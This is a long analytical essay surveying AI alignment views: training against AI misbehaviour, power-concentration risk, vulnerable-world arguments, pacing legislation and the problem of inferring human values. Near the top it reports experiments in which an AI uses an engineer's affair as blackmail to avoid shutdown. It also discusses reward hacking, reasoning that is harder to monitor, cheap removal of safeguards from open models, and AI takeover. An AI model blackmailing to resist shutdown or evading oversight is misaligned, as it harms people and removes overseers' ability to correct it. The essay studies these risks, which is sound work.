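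The advice data contained no cases in which the AI itself had to act, yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas models trained on the test-like dilemmas could score well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. The quality of the reasoning made the difference. To produce the data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

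The distinction between outer and inner alignment fits this failure only roughly. The AI did the right thing in every training example of resisting temptation, yet most of the misbehaviour remained, so the problem was mainly one of generalisation, which is an inner problem. There was also an outer problem. When Kutasov and colleagues selected examples using the model that predicted human preferences in Claude's training, the results were even worse, apparently because that model judged such situations poorly. Christiano's split describes the failure more clearly. In one of the quoted responses, the AI recognises that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, and argues that shutdown would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal. It understood the situation well enough, so the change had to be in what it was trying to do.

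Turner's account best explains why the remedy worked. Two sets of examples that end in the same correct action can build different dispositions, and the reasons given for the action affect which one develops. But the account would have fit equally well if the reasons had made no difference, so the experiment supports Turner's choice of question more than any particular prediction.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, and so did the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards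 in environments that encourage it. They worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, could not fully explain why the methods worked, and could not rule out harmful behaviour that their tests missed.

### How far the lessons carry

Others have had less success with documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on texts about misaligned AI, between pretraining and the final stages of training. This made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the texts, but the effect tended to disappear once they trained it to reason. It also did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where training on documents about aligned AI produced much the same scores. These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the documents and models differed, but together they suggest that success depends on details nobody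 yet understands.

The prospects look better for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. An improvement on a known failure can therefore carry over to new tests of that failure, but the results don't show whether it also prevents failures that nobody has thought to measure.

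Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about the models companies use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgement, not an experimental result, but it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, and the company had good reason to want those methods to be enough. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic and contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, had taken a similar position a year before Lindsey. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

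Lindsey also reports that the written reasoning of newer models is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes all these splits harder to apply, because a developer who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether a model has adopted the intended goal or a different one that leads to the same actions for now.

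## Power as the hazard, whoever holds it

Even if developers corrected every wrong goal, obedient AI would still give more power to whoever commanded it, including a health minister who wanted to remove certain patients from the waiting list. Some writers therefore see the danger as a rapid gain in power, whatever the AI's goals are and whoever gains it. This view implies restricting access to dangerous capabilities, strengthening society's defences or slowing AI development.

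### Flint's argument

Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, asked how little a person has to believe about AI to have reason to worry about it. His argument does not assume that AI systems will have goals, that progress will be sudden or that a single system will dominate. It has five premises:

1. Every system with much power over the future, such as a government, a court or a financial market, has so far needed people as components.
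2. AI may soon let people build powerful systems that need no human components.
3. Once people can build a powerful kind of system, they usually end up using it for their own goals.
4. People are good at improving things by trial and error, and they will be able to improve every part of these new systems.
5. Quick gains in human power have tended to raise existential risk.

The first four premises imply that people will gain a lot of power within years or decades. Together with the fifth, they imply that existential risk will rise unless someone takes care to prevent it.

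A court illustrates the first premise, since nobody would serve a summons if its judges and clerks all stayed at home. Google's search engine answers queries automatically, but it would stop working without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The fourth premise explains why removing people would speed things up. Engineers have spent decades improving aeroplanes and telephones by trial and error, but they cannot do the same with human minds, so every powerful institution has contained human parts that nobody could upgrade.

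Flint remarks that the people inside a system generally cannot influence it or shut it down, but occasionally they can. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives two examples in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo, and in 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Nielsen credits each of them with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. Nobody can intervene this way in a system with no human components, so losing those components could be dangerous even if the system never improved.

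### What the history supports

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Flint defends it by comparing existential risk today with the risk a few thousand years ago, leaving AI out so that the argument is not circular. That comparison seems right. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, our chance of surviving those 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. Natural risk was therefore probably far lower than that, and if today's risk is substantial, people have created most of it.

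The period in between fits the premise less well. Nielsen observes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not have driven humanity extinct, and that by 1960 they plausibly could. So more than a century of industrialisation before 1900 had multiplied human power while barely changing the risk of extinction. The record looks more like a long flat stretch followed by a jump when one technology arrived than like the ten-thousand-year upward trend Flint describes. A single jump is not much to extrapolate from. We also can't tell from it whether the danger came from gaining power quickly or from having it at all, since nuclear weapons might have been just as dangerous if they had taken 50 years to develop.

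Some gains in power have reduced risk. Astronomers can now find large asteroids decades before they might hit Earth. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, while human power has grown in most other respects. Flint accepts such cases and claims only that risk rises by default. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. This would probably go badly, but might go well if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser.

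These objections don't refute the narrower premise that some gains in power open a new route to catastrophe and that institutions can take decades to deal with it. This premise is enough to justify paying attention to AI, but it doesn't show how large the risk is or why AI in particular would open such routes.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, answers that question by arguing that any deep understanding of how the world works is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had only the benefits. An AI system that greatly speeds up science will therefore also speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, even if all its builders want only cures.

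How bad those discoveries could be depends partly on what nature permits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He assumed a world much like today's, in which states cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, no authority can settle serious disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. His types of vulnerability include:

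- a means of mass destruction so easy to obtain that a few malicious people suffice;
- a technology that gives powerful states a reason to attack first;
- a technology that gives a great many people a reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation;
- a technology with a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late.

Nielsen concentrates on an extreme version of the first type. He calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity or killing most people. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen thinks it very likely that some exist, but reports that well-informed people with other expertise think this extremely unlikely, and that neither side can prove its case. He argues that immense destruction can be cheap, though many people feel it cannot be, because one person can start a fire for nothing and cause billions of dollars of damage.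 In 2014, fire cost the United States about $55 billion in losses and another $273 billion in precautions.

A recipe is dangerous only if somebody uses it. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, tried to bring about the end of the world. It killed people in several attacks but never came close to its aim. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked. He also points to states and companies that want power over others and would build dangerous things to get it.

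Developers can train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks these safeguards are unstable because other people will build or modify systems without them. Armed forces will want unrestricted systems, and so will people who object to any limit on the search for truth. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. He cites a study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars further training an openly released model, making it much more helpful with dangerous biology.

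The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one developer's safeguards will fail. If ten organisations can build a dangerous system and each has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards intact, the chance that all ten do is 35%. With 50 organisations it is 0.5%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system depends on what safeguards its developers build in and how they test them (Amodei, 2026). This is true of each system, but an attacker can choose the least careful developer's product. Nielsen's conclusion is weaker while only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. He accepts that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, but expects cheap ones to follow.

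### Whether alignment work adds to the danger

Nielsen argues, more contentiously, that much alignment research has made catastrophe more likely. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers developed and which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects the pattern to continue, because each advance in alignment makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments, which attracts investment and brings dangerous capabilities closer. He does not deny that AI systems could escape control or that people need aligned ones, but he objects that researchers treat one necessary part of safety as the whole.

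In *Which Future?* Nielsen explains why he expects the other parts to be neglected. Companies supply safety when accidents hurt their customers immediately and visibly. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because a crash is ruinous for business. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects the worst effects of superintelligence to be slow to appear, hard to attribute to any company and mixed up with large benefits. He therefore advises leaving alignment to the companies, which will pay for it anyway, and working on governance and defences that nobody has a commercial reason to provide.

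This argument doesn't establish that alignment work does harm. If companies would pay for the work whoever did it, one more alignment researcher hardly speeds up AI development, because the company would otherwise have hired somebody else. That suggests the work achieves little. The charge of harm is more plausible for the people who developed the early techniques, when few others were working on them. It is also more plausible for work on learning people's wishes, which companies want, than for work on limiting optimisation, which makes their products less useful.

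In his 2025 essay, Nielsen expected technologies that enhance human intelligence, such as brain implants, to increase the danger; by the 2026 essay, he was unsure whether they would increase or reduce it. He also stopped treating the world as either vulnerable or not. He now describes vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on institutions as well as nature, because people will never invent most possible technologies, and institutions influence which ones they do invent.

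### Bostrom's four responses

Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safer. Each of them would restrict people's freedom in a different way.

Governments could restrict technological development so that the dangerous means never exist. Researchers would lose some freedom to investigate and publish, and everyone would lose any benefits of the forbidden work. Bostrom thought that stopping technology altogether was neither realistic nor desirable. He preferred to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development.

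A second possibility is to change people's motives so that nobody wants to cause devastation. This would have to work almost perfectly. If one adult in a million would use a cheap means of mass destruction, the world has about 6,000 such people, and changing the minds of 99% of them would still leave 60. A programme effective enough would probably intrude on people's minds far more than any government does now.

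States could instead watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. Bostrom described an extreme version in which each person permanently wears a device with cameras and microphones. People would lose nearly all their privacy, and a government could also use the system to find its critics. Policing individuals would not stop one state from attacking another. Bostrom suggested much stronger global governance to prevent that, but countries would lose much of their independence. If a world authority became oppressive, people could not escape it by moving to another country.

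Bostrom concluded that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much more preventive policing and global governance. This conclusion is conditional, because he did not try to prove that the world is vulnerable. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the harm that heavy reliance on governance could do. His warning is especially relevant to people who regard power itself as the hazard, because a state that can watch everyone has gained the kind of power they fear.

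Nielsen accepts that safety often requires surveillance, as it does for fires, aviation and nuclear materials, but wants technology to limit what the watchers can learn. Encryption, for example, can let a supplier of synthetic DNA check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without being able to read the order. Another technique would let inspectors confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. He says nobody yet knows how to build whole surveillance systems on this principle.

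### Defences and access

One of the best objections to the power account is that AI will make defenders more powerful as well as attackers. Whether this is enough depends on how much AI speeds up each side. Suppose a dangerous new capability appears once every 20 years and society takes ten years to build a defence against it. By a standard result about queues, the average number of undefended dangers is the rate at which they appear multiplied by the time each one lasts, so here it is 1/20 × 10 = 0.5. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent and does nothing for defence, the average rises to 5. If AI also halves the time it takes to build a defence, the average is 2.5. Society would have to build defences ten times as fast to bring it back to 0.5.

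Nielsen doubts that it could, because superintelligence might uncover threats ten or a hundred times as fast as people do, while defences often require a whole society to act. Fire safety depends on building materials, inspections, alarms and fire brigades, which took a very long time to develop, rather than on matches that can't burn houses. He suggests protecting buildings against disease in a similar way. Lab space built to contain dangerous microbes costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco, so rich countries could afford much better protection if outbreaks became common or severe enough.

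The balance probably differs between fields. Defenders may well keep up in software, where a company whose AI finds a flaw can send a repair to millions of computers within days. Refitting every school and office takes decades, however quickly AI designs the equipment. Strong defences in most fields would not make up for a weak one elsewhere, because an attacker needs only one route.

A danger with no possible defence stays undefended, however slowly such dangers appear. Society can only avoid discovering it or keep people from using it. Limits on access have worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, because the necessary material is scarce and governments guard it. For AI, they could include not publishing the most capable models and checking who wants to use certain functions. These limits would leave the capability with a few companies and governments. Nielsen wants to spread power beyond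 the AI companies, and tentatively favours publishing even the most advanced models so that outsiders can test them. That position is hard to reconcile with his argument that anyone who has a published model can cheaply remove its safeguards.

### Limits on the pace of development

Another objection is that institutions have coped with dangerous technologies before. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Nielsen adds that if people in 5000 BCE had imagined everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have predicted ruin, but societies developed the rule of law and the separation of powers instead.

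The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would still have been 44%. At the same rate, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years would be about 0.004%. The older successes are better evidence that institutions can adapt, but they took generations, which is the main reason to control how fast AI improves.

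Flint argued in 2021 that nobody was trying to choose a wise speed for deploying AI, since companies were deploying it about as fast as supply and demand would dictate. That has begun to change. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a country or worldwide. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes it from a pause, since pacing lets society speed up when its defences are good and slow down when they are not. But he complains that nobody has settled how it would work.

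In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown because efforts to prevent harm need time to keep up. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produced a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about a sixth, while a 90-day wait could double it. The actual effect would be smaller because older models could continue the research during the wait.

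The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would give the government much more control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would let a federal testing body require AI companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. The body could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally, which matters on the power account because a company can gain power from a model it never releases.

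As of 4 December, the act was still a discussion draft, not a formal bill. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a release carried by Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. One of the act's three sponsors is a Republican. The power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028.

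SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December, would start sooner. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to frontier AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) also endorses it and says it could lead to absolute limits on capability.

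The effect of a limit on pace depends on its form. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate roughly that a 15% cap on the computing power used to advance capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves its own successors) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. In the earlier calculation, a delay gives society an extra year to prepare, but the number of undefended dangers eventually reaches the same level. Lowering that level requires a lasting reduction in the rate of discovery.

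A country that slows its own companies may also lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow Chinese companies too, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced. This holds only while Chinese companies depend on American progress. A regulator that decides how fast AI may improve would also hold considerable power, so the case for pacing depends on courts and legislatures being able to check the regulator.

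### When the AI acts alone

Nielsen says that whether AI escapes human control is not fundamental to whether superintelligence poses an existential risk, or to how people should avert that risk. The first claim is convincing, because someone who thinks a machine rebellion is absurd can still worry about what people would do with the machines.

The second claim is much harder to accept, because several remedies for dangerous power assume that a person holds it. Checking customers' identities keeps a capability from malicious people, but does nothing about a system that already has the capability and pursues aims of its own. Preventive policing has the same limitation because it watches people. A rogue AI might not need a recipe for ruin if companies had already put it in charge of enough robots and infrastructure. Slower development and stronger defences help against both people and AI, but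 a shutdown order helps only if the system obeys it or people can enforce it.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single AI system comes to dominate the world, alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still serve the larger goal of making superintelligence safe, and that companies would supply plenty of it. He thinks alignment work has probably made such a system less likely ever to arrive, but has also brought forward the date when it could. This does not really answer the objection, because companies pay for systems that behave well in ordinary use, and a system that dominates the world would be in a situation where nobody had tested it.

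Flint's position is easier to defend. He thinks goals and agency are central to solving the problem but not to the problem itself. Under his argument, the period in which people gain power could last only minutes before AI takes control. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on what the AI was trying to do.

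## Human values that are unsettled or unknown

Suppose the health ministry could give its booking agent exactly the goal it chose, and the courts kept the ministry's power in check. Someone would still have to decide whether a sick child should go ahead of a pensioner who has waited longer. Some writers locate the problem in unsettled human values like these. An AI system cannot match people's true objective if they have not settled on one, and remedies in which a system learns its goal from people depend on there being a definite goal to learn.

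On this view, people may not know what they value, they may disagree with each other, and their values may change, partly under the influence of AI. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. More information could help a doctor who has never thought about how to rank children and pensioners, but it will not reconcile two doctors who have thought about it for years. If those two reach a compromise, it may no longer suit either of them after a decade of taking an AI agent's advice.

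### What choices can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching what people choose cannot reveal what they value without further assumptions. They describe a person using a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two.

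For example, a patient needs an operation. She chooses the nearby hospital over a better one further away, a morning over an afternoon, and a date in June over one in March. At least three explanations fit her choices perfectly:

| Explanation | Value to her of each option she took | Value of each option she refused | How she decides | What an agent should book for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | What she chose |
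| She is perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | The opposite of what she chose |
| She has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits, whatever the values | Anything |

Watching her make more choices would not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover them. Asking her would not help either, because her answers are also behaviour, and a perfectly irrational person would say the opposite of what she wants. A friend might offer a fourth explanation, that she wants to get well soon but keeps putting off surgery because it frightens her. Most people would find that more believable than any explanation in the table, but her choices are no more evidence for it than for the others.

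Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and the three explanations in the table are very simple by this measure. Once a program describes everything the patient does, it takes only a little more code to add that she wants whatever she does, or that she wants nothing. Putting a minus sign in front of both her wants and her way of pursuing them also reverses any explanation while hardly changing the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between a sensible account of her wants and its exact opposite.

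The friend's explanation is probably longer than those in the table, because it has to specify how much fear affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants has to separate out every effect like this. They argue that this makes the explanation longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

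An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and which of their choices count as mistakes. Observation alone cannot supply these. They see "no reason for despair", because people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, which means people must already share many such assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up a lot of them, and would probably suggest that the patient was frightened. The result is therefore less of a practical obstacle than it first appears.

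The difficulty returns where people's assumptions differ, because whoever chooses the assumptions also partly chooses the values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

### Judgement far from familiar conditions

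Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that human judgement may have the same weakness as a trained AI system. Evolution and experience formed human judgement in a narrow range of conditions, and outside them it may give answers that are little better than random. In one of his examples, a player discovers that creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved in a computer game. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same computer? Gut feelings about people and animals are little help here. Leaving the game on is not a safe default, because it may use resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

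Dai thinks even a helpful AI system could exploit this weakness by accident. A system that searches hard for whatever people like most may find the equivalent of the meaningless images that fooled image-recognition networks. It might produce entertainment more addictive than any that exists now, or moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong.

Other systems may manipulate people's values on purpose, and Dai expects attackers to have the advantage. Someone training a system to persuade people only has to check whether those people changed their minds. A system that protects people has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would also miss information that might improve their values.

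One critic replied that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, and that people can use it to recognise when their intuitions are unreliable. Another thought the danger came from reasoning, because a gut feeling that killing is wrong may stop people from acting on a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people. Dai answers that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but that both sometimes err in the same direction, as they seem to in cults. His examples are better evidence that some people's judgement fails in some conditions than that human judgement generally fails outside a narrow range of familiar conditions.

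It is also not obvious how human values could be wrong if they are the standard for judging failure. A comment in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observes that a change that corrupts values according to one ethical system improves them according to another. Dai's argument therefore needs a standard other than what people want at the time, such as what they would endorse after careful thought in good conditions.

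### The case against satisfying preferences

Even if an AI system could read people's preferences perfectly, satisfying them might be a mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. Someone choosing between two careers may have clear values and still be unable to say which is better. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Patients who have always had poor care may ask for very little, and an agent that gave them only what they asked for would continue the neglect.

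One response is to aim for what people would prefer if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps when people change their minds after learning something. But people's preferences also drift, or change when they deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. A system that serves a person's present preferences may end up shifting or manipulating those preferences. To avoid this, its designers need to know which changes in values are legitimate.

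Combining the preferences of many people adds further problems. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if an AI system and everyone it serves obey the usual axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but these only make sense if one person's utility can be compared with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that utility theory can justify such comparisons.

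Weighting everyone's ratings equally can also give bad results. Suppose 100 people rate the harm done by an insulting image from 0 to 10. The five people it targets rate it 9 and the other 95 rate it 1, for an average of 1.4. A developer who relies on averages will train the system to treat the image as nearly harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who often also know more about the harm.

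Developers cannot use preferences alone to decide which preferences to count. This is a problem for anyone who might accept most of the criticism above but defend preferences by saying that developers have been counting the wrong ones or weighting them badly.

### Working out what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an extremely advanced AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does not help him. The AI would work out what everyone alive would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agreed.

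Yudkowsky treats an extrapolated wish as a weaker basis for action the greater its spread (how unpredictable it is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now). He wanted all three to count more heavily against causing something than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. This may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

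Yudkowsky's scheme does not require people to agree on everything. In the original version, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, covers what the AI should do when wishes do not converge. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

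The decisions would formally belong to humanity, but the programmers would choose the starting definitions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different results, even if the AI could later revise them. The programmers would also choose whom to count. One commenter on the Arbital page lists several options, including equal weight for everyone alive, weight according to present influence, and equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. The commenter does not think any of them is the obvious choice.

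The rules for combining wishes can be dangerous too. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Suppose also that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person decides everything. For everyone else, failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The spiteful 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would have reason to accept. In 2023 Yudkowsky added this objection to the page, credited it to Thomas Cederborg, and agreed that it rules out such a fallback.

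A cruel majority would also be a problem. Yudkowsky suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto a result they would find horrible. This might prevent a disaster, but it would give the AI's builders and funders a power that nobody else had.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here, since an AI that extrapolates a person's values has to know which of the person's choices are mistakes and which changes are improvements. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, argues more fundamentally that no set of values is the same in every environment, and that anyone who claims to understand their own values fully will be surprised by what they do in a new enough one. If this is right, two equally careful extrapolations could reach different answers. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to suspend itself or call a programmer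 if that happened, which would be safe but would leave the original question unanswered.

The Arbital page describes extrapolated volition as much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and recommends starting with systems that carry out limited tasks. For the systems companies are building now, the idea is more useful for describing what a fair answer might look like than for finding one.

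### Deliberating before irreversible choices

People could do the reflecting themselves. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity makes itself safe, then works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Slower AI development would provide some of the time for this.

Dai doubts that time is enough. He thinks people would also need a breakthrough in how to reason about such questions, one that leads to a method so convincing that everyone accepts it. He adds that morality is in large part a status game, in which people adopt values partly to raise their standing, and that few will discuss this openly because doing so lowers their status. If he is right, a longer debate could just as easily make people more fixed in their views as bring them to agreement.

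Everyone would in principle take part in the decision, but someone would have to say which choices are irreversible, stop impatient people from making them, and keep skilled persuaders, including AI systems, from taking over the discussion. Whoever held these considerable powers might come to want the waiting period to continue. Waiting would also harm people, most obviously those who will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

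If people still disagree after deliberating, they have to vote, bargain or divide up the available resources. Deliberation can still be worthwhile without consensus, because some disagreements about values are really disagreements about facts, which time and evidence can reduce. The case for deliberation is therefore strongest when delay does little harm and a mistake would be permanent.

### Norms suited to a role

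Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should give up looking for one objective that represents everybody and instead build many AI systems, each following norms suited to its role. An AI assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits being unsure what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, allows the user's values to change, and refuses to harm other people. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

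They argue that training from human feedback already works partly like this. The people who rate a model's answers are usually judging whether each answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they like it. The ratings are therefore judgments against a standard, though developers often describe them as preferences.

Under this proposal, the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its norms. Agreement is easier because they do not have to rank every possible outcome. Doctors and patients who disagree about whether to prioritise children or pensioners might all accept that the booking agent must never remove anyone from the list without telling them.

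Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several options for cases where negotiation fails. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. Developers can also use norms that people would agree to if they bargained. For systems that could do serious damage, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see reason to hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

These answers do not cover everything. Two groups cannot run separate queues for the same operating theatre, so the hospital still has to rank its patients. Predicting a hypothetical bargain requires modelling what each party wants, which brings back the problem of inferring values. Role norms work best where people already know what a good job looks like. No profession has norms for a system that redesigns an economy or decides how to treat the creatures in Dai's game, and those are the cases where unsettled values could do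 the most damage.

### Public input and institutions

Recent work pays more attention to who sets the norms. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment: a flawed objective, people's inability to see or verify what a system is doing, and conflict among its principals, the people it acts for or affects. Fixing the first two does not fix the third, because a transparent system with an accurate objective can still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, and that as circumstances change, institutions must keep reassessing whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides.

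*Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends public deliberation about which risks matter most, and also about what abilities AI models should develop in their users and which ideas of well-being should guide the trade-offs in a model's constitution. It proposes that communities with different conceptions of a good life have real authorship of the models that serve them.

Who decides then depends on easily overlooked details, such as who invites the participants, words the questions and converts the answers into training data. A company that runs its own consultation can do all three. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, point out that agreement at one level of society can conflict with agreement at another. In their example of online content moderation, a company can obey national law and satisfy its shareholders while its recommendations divide its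 users. They also warn that methods which merely align a population with its government would strengthen oppressive states.

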